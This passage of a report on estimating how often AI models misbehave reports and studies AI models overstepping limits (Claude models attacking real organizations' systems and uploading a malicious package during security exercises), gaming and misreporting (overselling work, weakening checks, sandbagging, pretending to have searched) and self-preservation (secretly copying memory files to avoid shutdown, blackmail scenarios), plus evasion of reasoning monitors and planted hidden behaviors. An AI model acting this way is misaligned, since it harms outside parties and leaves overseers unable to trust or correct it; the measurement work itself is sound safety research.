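A much simpler forecast is that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but it was no better on average by the score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. It did better on large changes, which matter most to a developer, and was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

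### Rates on prompts chosen because they cause trouble

The same study tested how well failure rates on selected prompts predict rates in real use. OpenAI's standard safety tests include a set called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Like an investigator's best finds, these prompts were kept because they worked. The table compares GPT-5.4's failure rates on them with its rates in real use. The last column is the first rate divided by the second.

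| Behavior | Challenging Prompts | Real use, per 100,000 replies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Help with nonviolent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

The ratio varies twentyfold among the first four behaviors, and the test found no failures for the fifth. A developer therefore can't divide every test result by the same number to get a behavior's frequency in real use. Sexual content was far more common in real use than graphic violence, although the test results suggested the opposite.

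Williams and colleagues also fitted a separate conversion for each behavior, using results from three earlier models. The simulation still gave the closer forecast for six of nine behaviors. In 13 cases where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the selected prompts predicted the direction correctly 7 times, which is about chance, while the simulation did so 12 times.

### Where the forecasts fail

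The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Such an error could arise because people asked the new model different things, or because the simulation differed from the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but most of the largest errors appeared again, so they came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

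This is good evidence that earlier conversations can stand in for later ones, at least when one chatbot replaces a similar one. Williams and colleagues warn against extending this conclusion to a model with major new abilities, because people might use it in new ways. For a typical behavior, the rate also varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation, but reports of rates from real use should evidently include the date as well as the model's name.

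The agreement between forecasts and outcomes is also weak evidence that the judge is right, because the same judge scored both. If the judge missed half of all lies, the forecast and the observed rate would both be half the true rate and would still agree.

The method's main limit is that it can miss rare behavior, as Eshra and colleagues also point out. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service that sends a billion replies a day, a behavior just below that rate would occur almost 5,000 times a day. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case.

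Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often than they occur in real use and then correcting for the difference, which is a form of importance sampling. A developer who samples from a log chooses how much to favor each kind of conversation, and so knows the weights needed for the correction. But the method can only detect a failure if the log contains a conversation that triggers it.

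Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so the study also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error across three releases was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for conversations with much older models. But WildChat users were also talking to ChatGPT, so the collection might predict another company's traffic less well.

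Agents are harder to replay, because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed, and an unreleased model could do damage if it acted on live systems. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They then asked a model to pick the real session out of a pair. At first, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood then, past tool results and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

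### Two groups of programmers, two rates

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a Transluce study, counts misbehavior in about 8,600 real programming sessions instead of forecasting it. Some sessions come from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own staff. The study covers overselling, which means making work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, which means weakening a check on the agent's own work without permission.

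Claude Opus 5 judged each session using a written guide. For monitor evasion, the judge had to decide whether a check existed, whether it applied to the work, whether the agent weakened it, and whether the user had knowingly allowed that. A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed work reaching a live product, or if the agent's conduct was flagrant. Doubtful cases counted as not severe. While developing the guide, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every severe rating and revised the guide where the two models disagreed.

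| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The results for monitor evasion come from 4,990 SWE-chat sessions and 3,671 Transluce sessions. The gap is too large to be due to chance. The Transluce rate rounds to 0.0%, which means there was at most one severe case in those sessions. If the sessions are independent, the underlying rate is below about 0.13% with 95% confidence.

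The opportunity to misbehave may explain much of the difference. An agent can't evade a check in a session that has none, and according to the study, many sessions require no review. Suppose an agent severely evades 4% of checks. It would do so in 2% of sessions with programmers who set up a check in half of their sessions, and in 0.04% of sessions with programmers who set one up in one session in a hundred.

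One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 severe cases, almost half of the total, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. Without those cases, the SWE-chat rate would fall from 1.9% to roughly 1%. That is below the standard 95% interval of about 1.5% to 2.3%, which treats the sessions as independent.

Claude Opus 4.6 ran nearly four-fifths of the SWE-chat sessions in the monitor-evasion count, so the overall rate largely describes that model in those users' projects. Its total monitor-evasion rate was 16.0% and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.0%, but people gave the models different work, and the study warns against comparing the models.

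Both rates come from real use, but neither is the rate for coding agents in general. A company could better estimate its own rate by checking which group its projects resemble, or by running the same judge on its own sessions. The rate per applicable check would probably apply to its projects better than the rate per session.

The judge's errors could make the figures too low or too high. The judge could miss lies by omission, which are hard to spot without checking the whole session, and it could count cases where the user had silently accepted the shortcut. For example, one user kept asking for more changes while the agent repeatedly overrode the project's protections.

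### When a model suspects a test

Real use gives a chatbot or coding agent few reasons to suspect a test, but a model may recognize a staged scenario as one. This evaluation awareness can bias a measured rate in either direction. The model may behave better than usual because it suspects that someone is checking, or worse because it treats the situation as fiction in which nobody can get hurt.

Models recognize most standard tests easily. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. The model labeled as tests 99% to 100% of the records from six groups of tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

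A model can recognize a test when asked without thinking about it during the task. GPT-5.2 recognized every record from the programming benchmark SWE-Bench as a test, but its reasoning during those tasks never mentioned a test of its alignment. Its reasoning did mention one in 26.8% of runs in scenarios designed to reveal scheming, meaning covert action against the developer's wishes, and in 0.018% of real conversations. A model's suspicion that it is being tested is therefore most likely to affect results in tests for the most worrying behavior.

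Lynch and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests a model can behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested, then ran a scenario in which the model could resort to blackmail. The blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. The intervention could have weakened the model's caution in some other way, but the result is a good reason not to treat the original 0% as the rate in real use.

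The problem has grown with newer models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed more evaluation awareness in tests by the safety lab Apollo Research. According to the AI news site Transformer, Apollo therefore concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

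Replaying real tasks partly addresses the gap between tests and real use. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's commentary, reports that the system card includes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Realistic tasks give the model less reason to suspect a test, but some judges still rely on its written reasoning to detect deception. In its safety overview for the model, OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of that reasoning. This finding is based largely on tests that instructed the models to try.

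### Models that called real systems a simulation

Models have also harmed real organizations during tests that were meant to be isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security exercises. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, added a fourth incident. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

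Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic first took such statements at face value and suggested the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic later decided it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own words.

Anthropic had reason to change its mind after experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the system was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier history, were much more likely to think the system was real. Anthropic concludes that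 the model's reasoning was biased toward interpretations that let it continue the task.

The belief that the situation was fictional explains only part of what happened. If that belief had caused the attack, weakening it should have made the attack less likely. The explanation doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.7 at all, because the model recognized that its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

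It is often unclear whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested raises or lowers the rate of a behavior. Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced such suspicion in 12 of 20 runs of a scenario in which it sometimes secretly interfered with an experiment. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but Lynch and colleagues consider the samples too small to show whether suspicion mattered. Testers can't correct for evaluation awareness with a standard adjustment, because it may raise the rate in one model or scenario and lower it in another.

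### Staged scenarios and real incidents

A staged scenario doesn't show how often its situation arises in real use. A real incident shows that the situation arose at least once, but usually not how many times it arose without causing harm.

Anthropic's incidents, which involved seven runs, are unusual because the company published some of the numbers needed to calculate a rate. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found no other case as serious. That is one harmful run in about 69 million. Its first search covered about 141,000 security-test transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The first three incidents account for six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those transcripts. When Anthropic built an imitation of the Mythos 5 scenario, the model took a severely harmful action in roughly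 80% of runs.

These rates for much the same behavior range from nearly zero to 80%. The lowest rate is so small mainly because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no chance to attack anything. The highest applies to a model on a security exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the environment is real. It is the most relevant figure for a developer planning such an exercise, although it also comes from a simulation. In that simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had rates of about 30%, and they took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems.

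Most incidents are reported without a count of how many times the behavior could have occurred. In early 2026, an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him. Nobody knows how many agents have had work rejected without reacting this way, so we can't estimate from this case whether it happens after one rejection in ten or one in a million. We also can't rank developers by their number of incidents, because a company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more of them, and Anthropic's own first search missed the fourth incident.

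An incident can still refute the claim that a behavior occurs only in scenarios researchers have invented. It can also reveal situations that the tests left out. Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misbehavior this severe, and the company had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access. The earlier cases may therefore be relevant to ordinary deployments despite the misconfiguration. But the models in both kinds of incident were running without their usual security safeguards, so neither shows how often the product that customers use would act this way.

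A test based on a real incident may not reproduce the original behavior. Lynch and colleagues wrote a scenario inspired by the matplotlib case, but in theirs Gemini, told to accept a shutdown, secretly copied its memory files instead. The rates they measured also depend partly on which draft of a scenario they kept. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked confidential information outside its fictional company in none of 20 runs of the final version of one scenario, but earlier versions with a more active human character had produced higher rates.

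### What observed behavior implies about a new situation

More data would narrow many of these uncertainties, but some would remain however long we watched a model. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) suppose that an observer has unlimited data about an agent in one environment, and work out which choices the observer could rule out if the environment changed. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to work best, and that its expectations are correct for the original environment.

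In their example, a medical system chooses between treatments A and B. It has learned exactly how often each one works. Among its patients, 40% have a certain blood pressure reading. A works for half of these patients (20% of all patients), and B works for all of them (40% of all patients). If a new drug then gave everyone that reading, B would seem clearly better.

But the observer has never seen the other 60% of patients with that reading, and doesn't know what the system expects to happen to them. Perhaps it expects A to work for all of them, or for none. If z stands for the reading, the expected success rate after the change must lie between

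P(success and z) and P(success and z) + 1 − P(z)

where P is the observed share of patients under that treatment. For A, this gives a range from 20% to 80%. For B, it runs from 40% to 100%. The ranges overlap, so the system might choose either treatment, and nothing in its past behavior could tell the observer which.

The width of the range is 1 − P(z), the share of cases in which the new condition was absent. If 90% of patients had already had the reading, and A worked for half of them and B for all of them, the ranges would be 45% to 55% for A and 90% to 100% for B. The observer could then be sure the system would not choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that for changes of this kind, the observer can rule out a choice only when some alternative's lowest possible value is above that choice's highest. Otherwise, two internal models of the world would fit all the evidence but lead to different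 actions.

Language models may not satisfy the assumptions, since they don't reliably choose the best action or predict its effects correctly. The positive half of the result is therefore hard to use as a safety guarantee. The negative half is more troubling, because a less consistent agent is presumably no easier to predict.

The formula for the range doesn't require a rational agent, so we can also apply it to evaluation awareness. Gemini interfered secretly and without voicing suspicion in 4 of 20 runs, or 20%. It voiced suspicion in another 12, or 60%. Ignoring the uncertainty from having only 20 runs, its rate in the same scenario with all suspicion removed could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Using only the 8 runs without voiced suspicion gives an estimate of 50%, which assumes that the runs with and without suspicion were otherwise alike.

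Suspicion of being tested can distort measured rates much less when it is rare. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with GPT-5.2, the model mentioned an alignment test in 0.007% of replies, or 7 in 100,000. If the model always voices its suspicion, removing that suspicion could change a measured rate by at most that amount. This is small compared with the 268 replies per 100,000 in which GPT-5.2 presented information as true despite indicating otherwise in its reasoning, but larger than the rate of unsafe help with self-harm, 5 per 100,000.

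## How much does a failed attempt to elicit a behavior count?

Developers often argue that a model is safe because they looked for a problem and didn't find one. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic made four general arguments that Claude Opus 4.6 poses little risk of sabotage. One was that an alignment assessment "found no evidence". METR mainly disagreed about the assessment's sensitivity, meaning how likely it was to detect a problem if there was one.

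How much a failed attempt to elicit a behavior counts depends on how the testers looked for it. If they drew a random sample and found nothing, they can calculate an upper limit on the behavior's frequency. If they ran a search instead, they can't calculate that limit, and they need to know how often the same search misses behavior that is present.

### A random sample with no hits

Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from a reference distribution, samples one response to each and finds no hits. If the behavior's frequency is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the frequency at which the tester would get no hits only 5% of the time:

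(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

For small f, the logarithm of 1 − f is about −f, so

f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, finding no cases of a behavior in 3,000 samples rules out a frequency above about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Ruling out a frequency above 1 in a million takes about 3 million samples. Even then, a service with a billion requests a day could have up to 1,000 cases a day.

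The limit holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. Kaur calculates that a model with no harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 requests has an upper limit of 0.57% on its rate of harmful responses. Kaur also compared AdvBench and a similar test, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Every AdvBench prompt asks for something harmful, so the model may well do better in ordinary use. But it could also do worse, for example by encouraging self-harm when a worried user has asked for nothing harmful.

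The rule also assumes independent draws, but test sets often contain many versions of the same prompt. If prompts come in families of m and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 2%. For a formal interval, Kaur recommends modeling the correlation directly.

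A sample with no harmful responses can be strong evidence about a common behavior but almost no evidence about a rare one. Kaur compares a model that fails at some rate with one that fails half as often. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean responses make the odds of the higher rate about 14 times lower. Even with one harmful response, the sample would favor the lower rate by a factor of about 7, because a 1% rate should have produced about five. If the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, 520 clean responses lower the odds of the higher rate by less than 3%. Lowering them a hundredfold would take about 92,000 clean responses.

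### A search with no hits

An investigator chooses its prompts, so 10,000 failed attempts could be 10,000 variations on one bad idea. The evidence depends on the miss rate, which is the share of cases in which the search fails although the behavior is present. By Bayes' rule,

P(present | failure) = prior × miss rate / (prior × miss rate + 1 − prior)

This assumes that the search never reports a behavior that is absent, which is reasonable if people check the hits.

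Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some behavior, and uses a method that finds 40% of the behaviors that are present. The miss rate is 60%, so one failure lowers the probability to 0.18/0.88, or about 20%. A second independent failure lowers it to about 13%. The developer would need eight independent failures to get below 1%.

Repeating the same method usually gains much less. Suppose the method can find only half of all such behaviors, and each run finds those 80% of the time. One run still finds 40% overall, so one failure still lowers the probability to about 20%. But a second failure lowers it only to 18.2%, and a thousand failures only to 17.6%. A different method would help only if it could find some of the behaviors that the first one can't.

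Counting every prompt in a search as a separate failure would exaggerate the evidence even more, since a whole adaptive search is only one trial. According to Kaur, another trial means starting from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

The developer also has to decide what "present" means, because a search will miss rare behaviors more often than common ones. The strong search described earlier succeeds 95% of the time when a behavior is common and 90% of the time when it is extremely rare. It is twice as likely to fail when the behavior is extremely rare, so a failure would lower a 10% probability that the behavior is common to about 5%.

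A more selective search provides much better evidence. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Getting the same evidence from random prompts would take about 4,400 clean responses if the unsafe model misbehaved once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one once in 2,000.

### Measuring miss rates with planted behaviors

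Researchers can't count the behaviors that everyone has missed, so they train known behaviors into models and test whether an investigator finds them. For example, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for such tests, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One model flatters every user, another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

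Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and planted each behavior by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models admitted to their behavior when asked, which would have made the test too easy. The researchers therefore used an automated red team to extract confessions and had a language model rewrite the answers without them. One version of the training taught models to imitate the rewritten answers. The other, which used a method called KTO, also taught them to avoid the original confessions, and it was more effective at preventing them. With two ways of planting and two ways of concealing each of the 14 behaviors, there were 56 models.

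The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and it did not know which behavior to look for. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a judge matched any guess to the planted behavior. The researchers tested 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs per model for each set. These are some of the results across all 56 models:

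| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated inputs | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, without generated inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's message instead of its own, and in prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer. These tools helped only when another model generated up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the investigator wrote its own inputs, it didn't use text completion at all in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering the target's internal activity toward honesty worsened the results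 because the targets often confessed to faults they didn't have.

The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the simpler concealment training, but in only 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations with KTO. Using text completion with generated inputs, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the first group. No tool raised its success rate on the second group by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

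For the developer with a 30% prior, one failure lowers the probability to about 5% if the miss rate is 13.4%, as for the best tool on the easiest group. If the miss rate is 77.8%, the average for the hardest group, the probability falls only to 25%. A developer doesn't know which group a new model resembles, which is why Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing methods on many kinds of planted models.

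The averages also combine behaviors the investigator nearly always found with ones it nearly always missed. With ordinary chat, it identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. On the easiest type of model, it identified opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Text completion with generated inputs raised that to 15 of 16. A second failure with ordinary chat is therefore weaker evidence that a behavior is absent than the average miss rate of 64.5% suggests.

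Identifying an unknown behavior is harder than eliciting a specified one, so these miss rates are probably too high for most of the searches in the earlier sections. A larger budget or a stronger investigator should lower them. On the other hand, an investigator with ten guesses may name the right behavior by luck. Every model in the collection has a planted behavior, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would guess flattery for a model that doesn't flatter.

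### Are planted behaviors easier to find than natural ones?

Planting a behavior in a model can leave traces that natural behaviors may lack. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject, such as baking or risky investments. Even on unrelated text, the change in the model's internal activity pointed to that subject. Investigators with access to these differences identified the general aim of the training more than twice as often as those limited to prompting. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces.

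Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in language models, including a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One of their detection tools was a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% when the quirk had been part of the model's original preference training, which is closer to how a natural behavior might arise. When they trained new models on the outputs of the models with planted quirks, the average fell to 16.3%.

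Training a behavior into a model clumsily can also hide it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined released models with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Their training had taught them to answer only yes or no, so they gave no reason when asked to explain a decision, which made the rule harder to discover. Among 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, a common tool for reading internal activity worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

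These comparisons mostly concern tools that look inside a model, so they provide less evidence about searches that use only prompts. For those searches, the behavior's frequency probably matters more. AuditBench's models often showed their behaviors in scenarios written to bring them out, while Chowdhury and colleagues found natural behaviors that appeared in only 1% of responses, even to prompts selected for them. A search that finds most of the planted behaviors could easily miss one that rare. But most natural behaviors haven't been deliberately trained to resist discovery, which should make them easier to find than AuditBench's. We see no good reason to assume that these two differences cancel out.

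Planting a behavior can also introduce unintended ones. An error in AuditBench's original KTO data caused some models to write the user's next message after their own answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from KTO models, so they corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An investigator could have mistaken this behavior for the planted one or wasted its budget on it.

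### Abilities that a model hides

A model may also perform worse on a test than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could detect it. A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, though two had distracting habits such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

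In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It caught Oak but missed Cedar, and it wrongly accused all three harmless models. The team concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a much smaller model, so its wrong answers looked like honest mistakes.

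In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on one correct solution restored its performance, so the team caught it. But the team lowered its suspicion of Oak and still accused two harmless models. The team had run out of time to try the training on the one task where Oak was sandbagging. When the researchers tried it later, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

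The team missed one of two sandbaggers in each phase. This suggests a miss rate of 50%, but with only two cases, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from so few models and a single blue team. The team also made false accusations. In the first phase, the only model it cleared was a sandbagger, so a clean result from this team was no reason to trust a model.

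Training on a demonstration is less useful for behaviors such as encouraging self-harm than for abilities. A model that solves a range of hard problems after seeing one solution probably had the ability already, but a model that encourages self-harm after training on an example may have learned to do so from the training. The method can mislead even for abilities, since one harmless model gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions after such training.

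### Why a search can miss a behavior

An attempt can fail because the investigator never tries the right kind of input. Petri's default scenarios mostly offer the target a chance to commit sabotage. AuditBench investigators given summaries of these conversations identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, down from 60 with ordinary chat, but identified deference to users who are wrong in 41 runs, up from 17. Testers can expose such gaps by planting a behavior for each kind of input they claim to cover, such as one that appears only in Polish or only after ten turns, and checking which ones the search finds.

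A search may also fail because every attempt scores zero, which leaves it no signal to learn from. Testers can check the recorded scores for this, then repeat the search with a smoother reward, such as the propensity bound, or practice on a modified target that shows the behavior more readily. If the resulting prompts work on the original target, the first search probably failed for lack of a signal.

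Investigators who take only one response per prompt can also miss a behavior by chance. If a prompt elicits the behavior 1% of the time, they will see no sign of it and discard the prompt in 99 cases out of 100. Angell and colleagues found harmful outputs that appeared only after thousands of samples. Investigators can check for such misses by drawing several hundred more responses to the most promising prompts.

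Sometimes the behavior appears and the judge overlooks it. One AuditBench model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and investigators misread this as flattery even though Petri's summaries described it directly. Testers can measure such errors by giving the judge transcripts that people have confirmed as examples of the behavior. Reading a random sample of the transcripts the judge called clean is less effective when the behavior is rare. If a person reads 300 of 10,000 such transcripts and finds no mistakes, the judge could still have missed about 100 cases.

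Software errors can also make elicitation appear to fail. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of automated tools for attacking computer systems, reports that testing software routinely records an attempt as a failure when the call crashes or the provider blocks the response. If a search would find 40% of the behaviors present but the software records a quarter of those successes as failures, the recorded success rate is 30%. *GreyZone* (2026) likewise warns that a timeout doesn't show that an agent resisted an attack. Counting unscored attempts separately from failures fixes this problem.

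Unscored attempts also make the rule of three less reliable. If 600 of 3,000 random draws crash and the rest don't show the behavior, the upper limit on its rate is about 1 in 800, as long as the crashes are unrelated to the behavior. If harmful responses are more likely to crash, perhaps because they are longer, the true rate could be far higher. Rerunning the lost prompts with a longer time limit would help show whether the crashes are hiding harmful responses.

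Finally, the target may recognize the test and behave better than usual. UK AISI found no sabotage of research by three Claude models and called this "encouraging initial evidence", but the models could partly recognize the scenarios that mattered for safety. METR also thinks evaluation awareness may have weakened Anthropic's assessment. Testers can check for this by making the scenario more realistic or suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion, and seeing whether the behavior becomes more common.

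Planted behaviors can hide this last problem. A model trained to misbehave at every opportunity will do so even in an obvious test, so the search will find its misbehavior more easily than that of a model that misbehaves only when it appears to be unobserved. Kaur points out that the measured success rate will then overstate how often the search would succeed on the real target. A better control would be a model trained to behave well whenever its input shows signs of a test.

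### From "hard to elicit" to "absent"

Repeated failures can support a precise claim about how hard a behavior is to elicit. Suppose testers run a whole search 20 times, starting from scratch each time, and every search fails. Because the searches are independent trials, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 14% on the chance that another such search would succeed. This limit is useful to a developer worried about attackers with the same tools and budget, but it doesn't apply to attackers with a different method. A prompting search could fail 20 times on Cedar, and someone with the password would still get its full performance on the first try.

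Kaur defends clean results against critics who consider safety tests close to worthless, but only as evidence of how often a model produces an output. Kaur argues that a clean test, however many prompts it contains, barely changes the odds that some procedure could make the model produce that output. Anthropic has similarly questioned whether its pre-release audits would expose a model that was deliberately trying to sabotage the company. METR and Anthropic both accept that the assessment found little, so they too disagree about how sensitive the assessment was.

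Repeated failures to elicit a behavior are weaker evidence that it is absent when the search methods tend to miss the same behaviors. Suppose three methods each find 80% of planted behaviors and miss independently of one another. If all three fail, a 30% prior probability that the behavior is present falls to about 0.3%. But if 10% of behaviors are out of reach of all three methods, perhaps because they need a trigger that nobody has thought of, the probability falls only to about 4%, even though each method still finds 80% overall. More runs of the same methods would barely lower it further.

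Researchers can't use planted behaviors to measure how large that unreachable share is, because they can plant only the kinds of behavior they have thought of. We therefore agree with the critics that failed searches can't establish that a behavior is absent, but a developer rarely needs to establish that. If many searches with low miss rates fail to find a behavior, it is unlikely to be both common and of a kind that the planted examples covered. For many products that is enough, unless the behavior would be catastrophic even once.

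### What to report about a failure

Readers can calculate almost nothing from the statement "We found no harmful behavior." Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. The model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, reports problems in 4 of 328 test prompts, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt. The rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users, could be anything from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts had one bad response, to 1.2%, if all five were bad.

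A report of a failed search should state the budget, the types of input, the number of samples per prompt and the results on planted behaviors. For example, a laboratory might report that it ran five separate searches of 2,000 attempts each, using English conversations of up to five turns and no tools. It sampled one response per prompt, then 300 more for the 20 highest-scoring prompts. The judge identified 48 of 50 known examples, and 3% of attempts went unscored. With the same total budget, the searches found 12 of 20 behaviors planted in similar models.

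In this invented report, the searches have an estimated miss rate of 40%, so a reader with a 30% prior that the model has the behavior should lower it to about 15% after a failed search. The estimate rests on only 20 planted behaviors, and its 95% interval runs from 19% to 64%, which gives a final probability between about 8% and 22%. Readers who doubt that the planted behaviors resemble natural ones can choose a higher miss rate and recalculate. The searches didn't cover agents or other languages, so they provide no direct evidence about either.

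In Kaur's template, developers also report how often the search succeeds against acceptably safe models, because a failed search is no evidence of safety if the search succeeds as often against safe models as against unsafe ones. Before they see the results, developers choose the smallest rate of the behavior they want to detect. Otherwise, a laboratory that found nothing in 520 prompts could decide afterward that it had only been worried about rates of 1 in 100 or higher.
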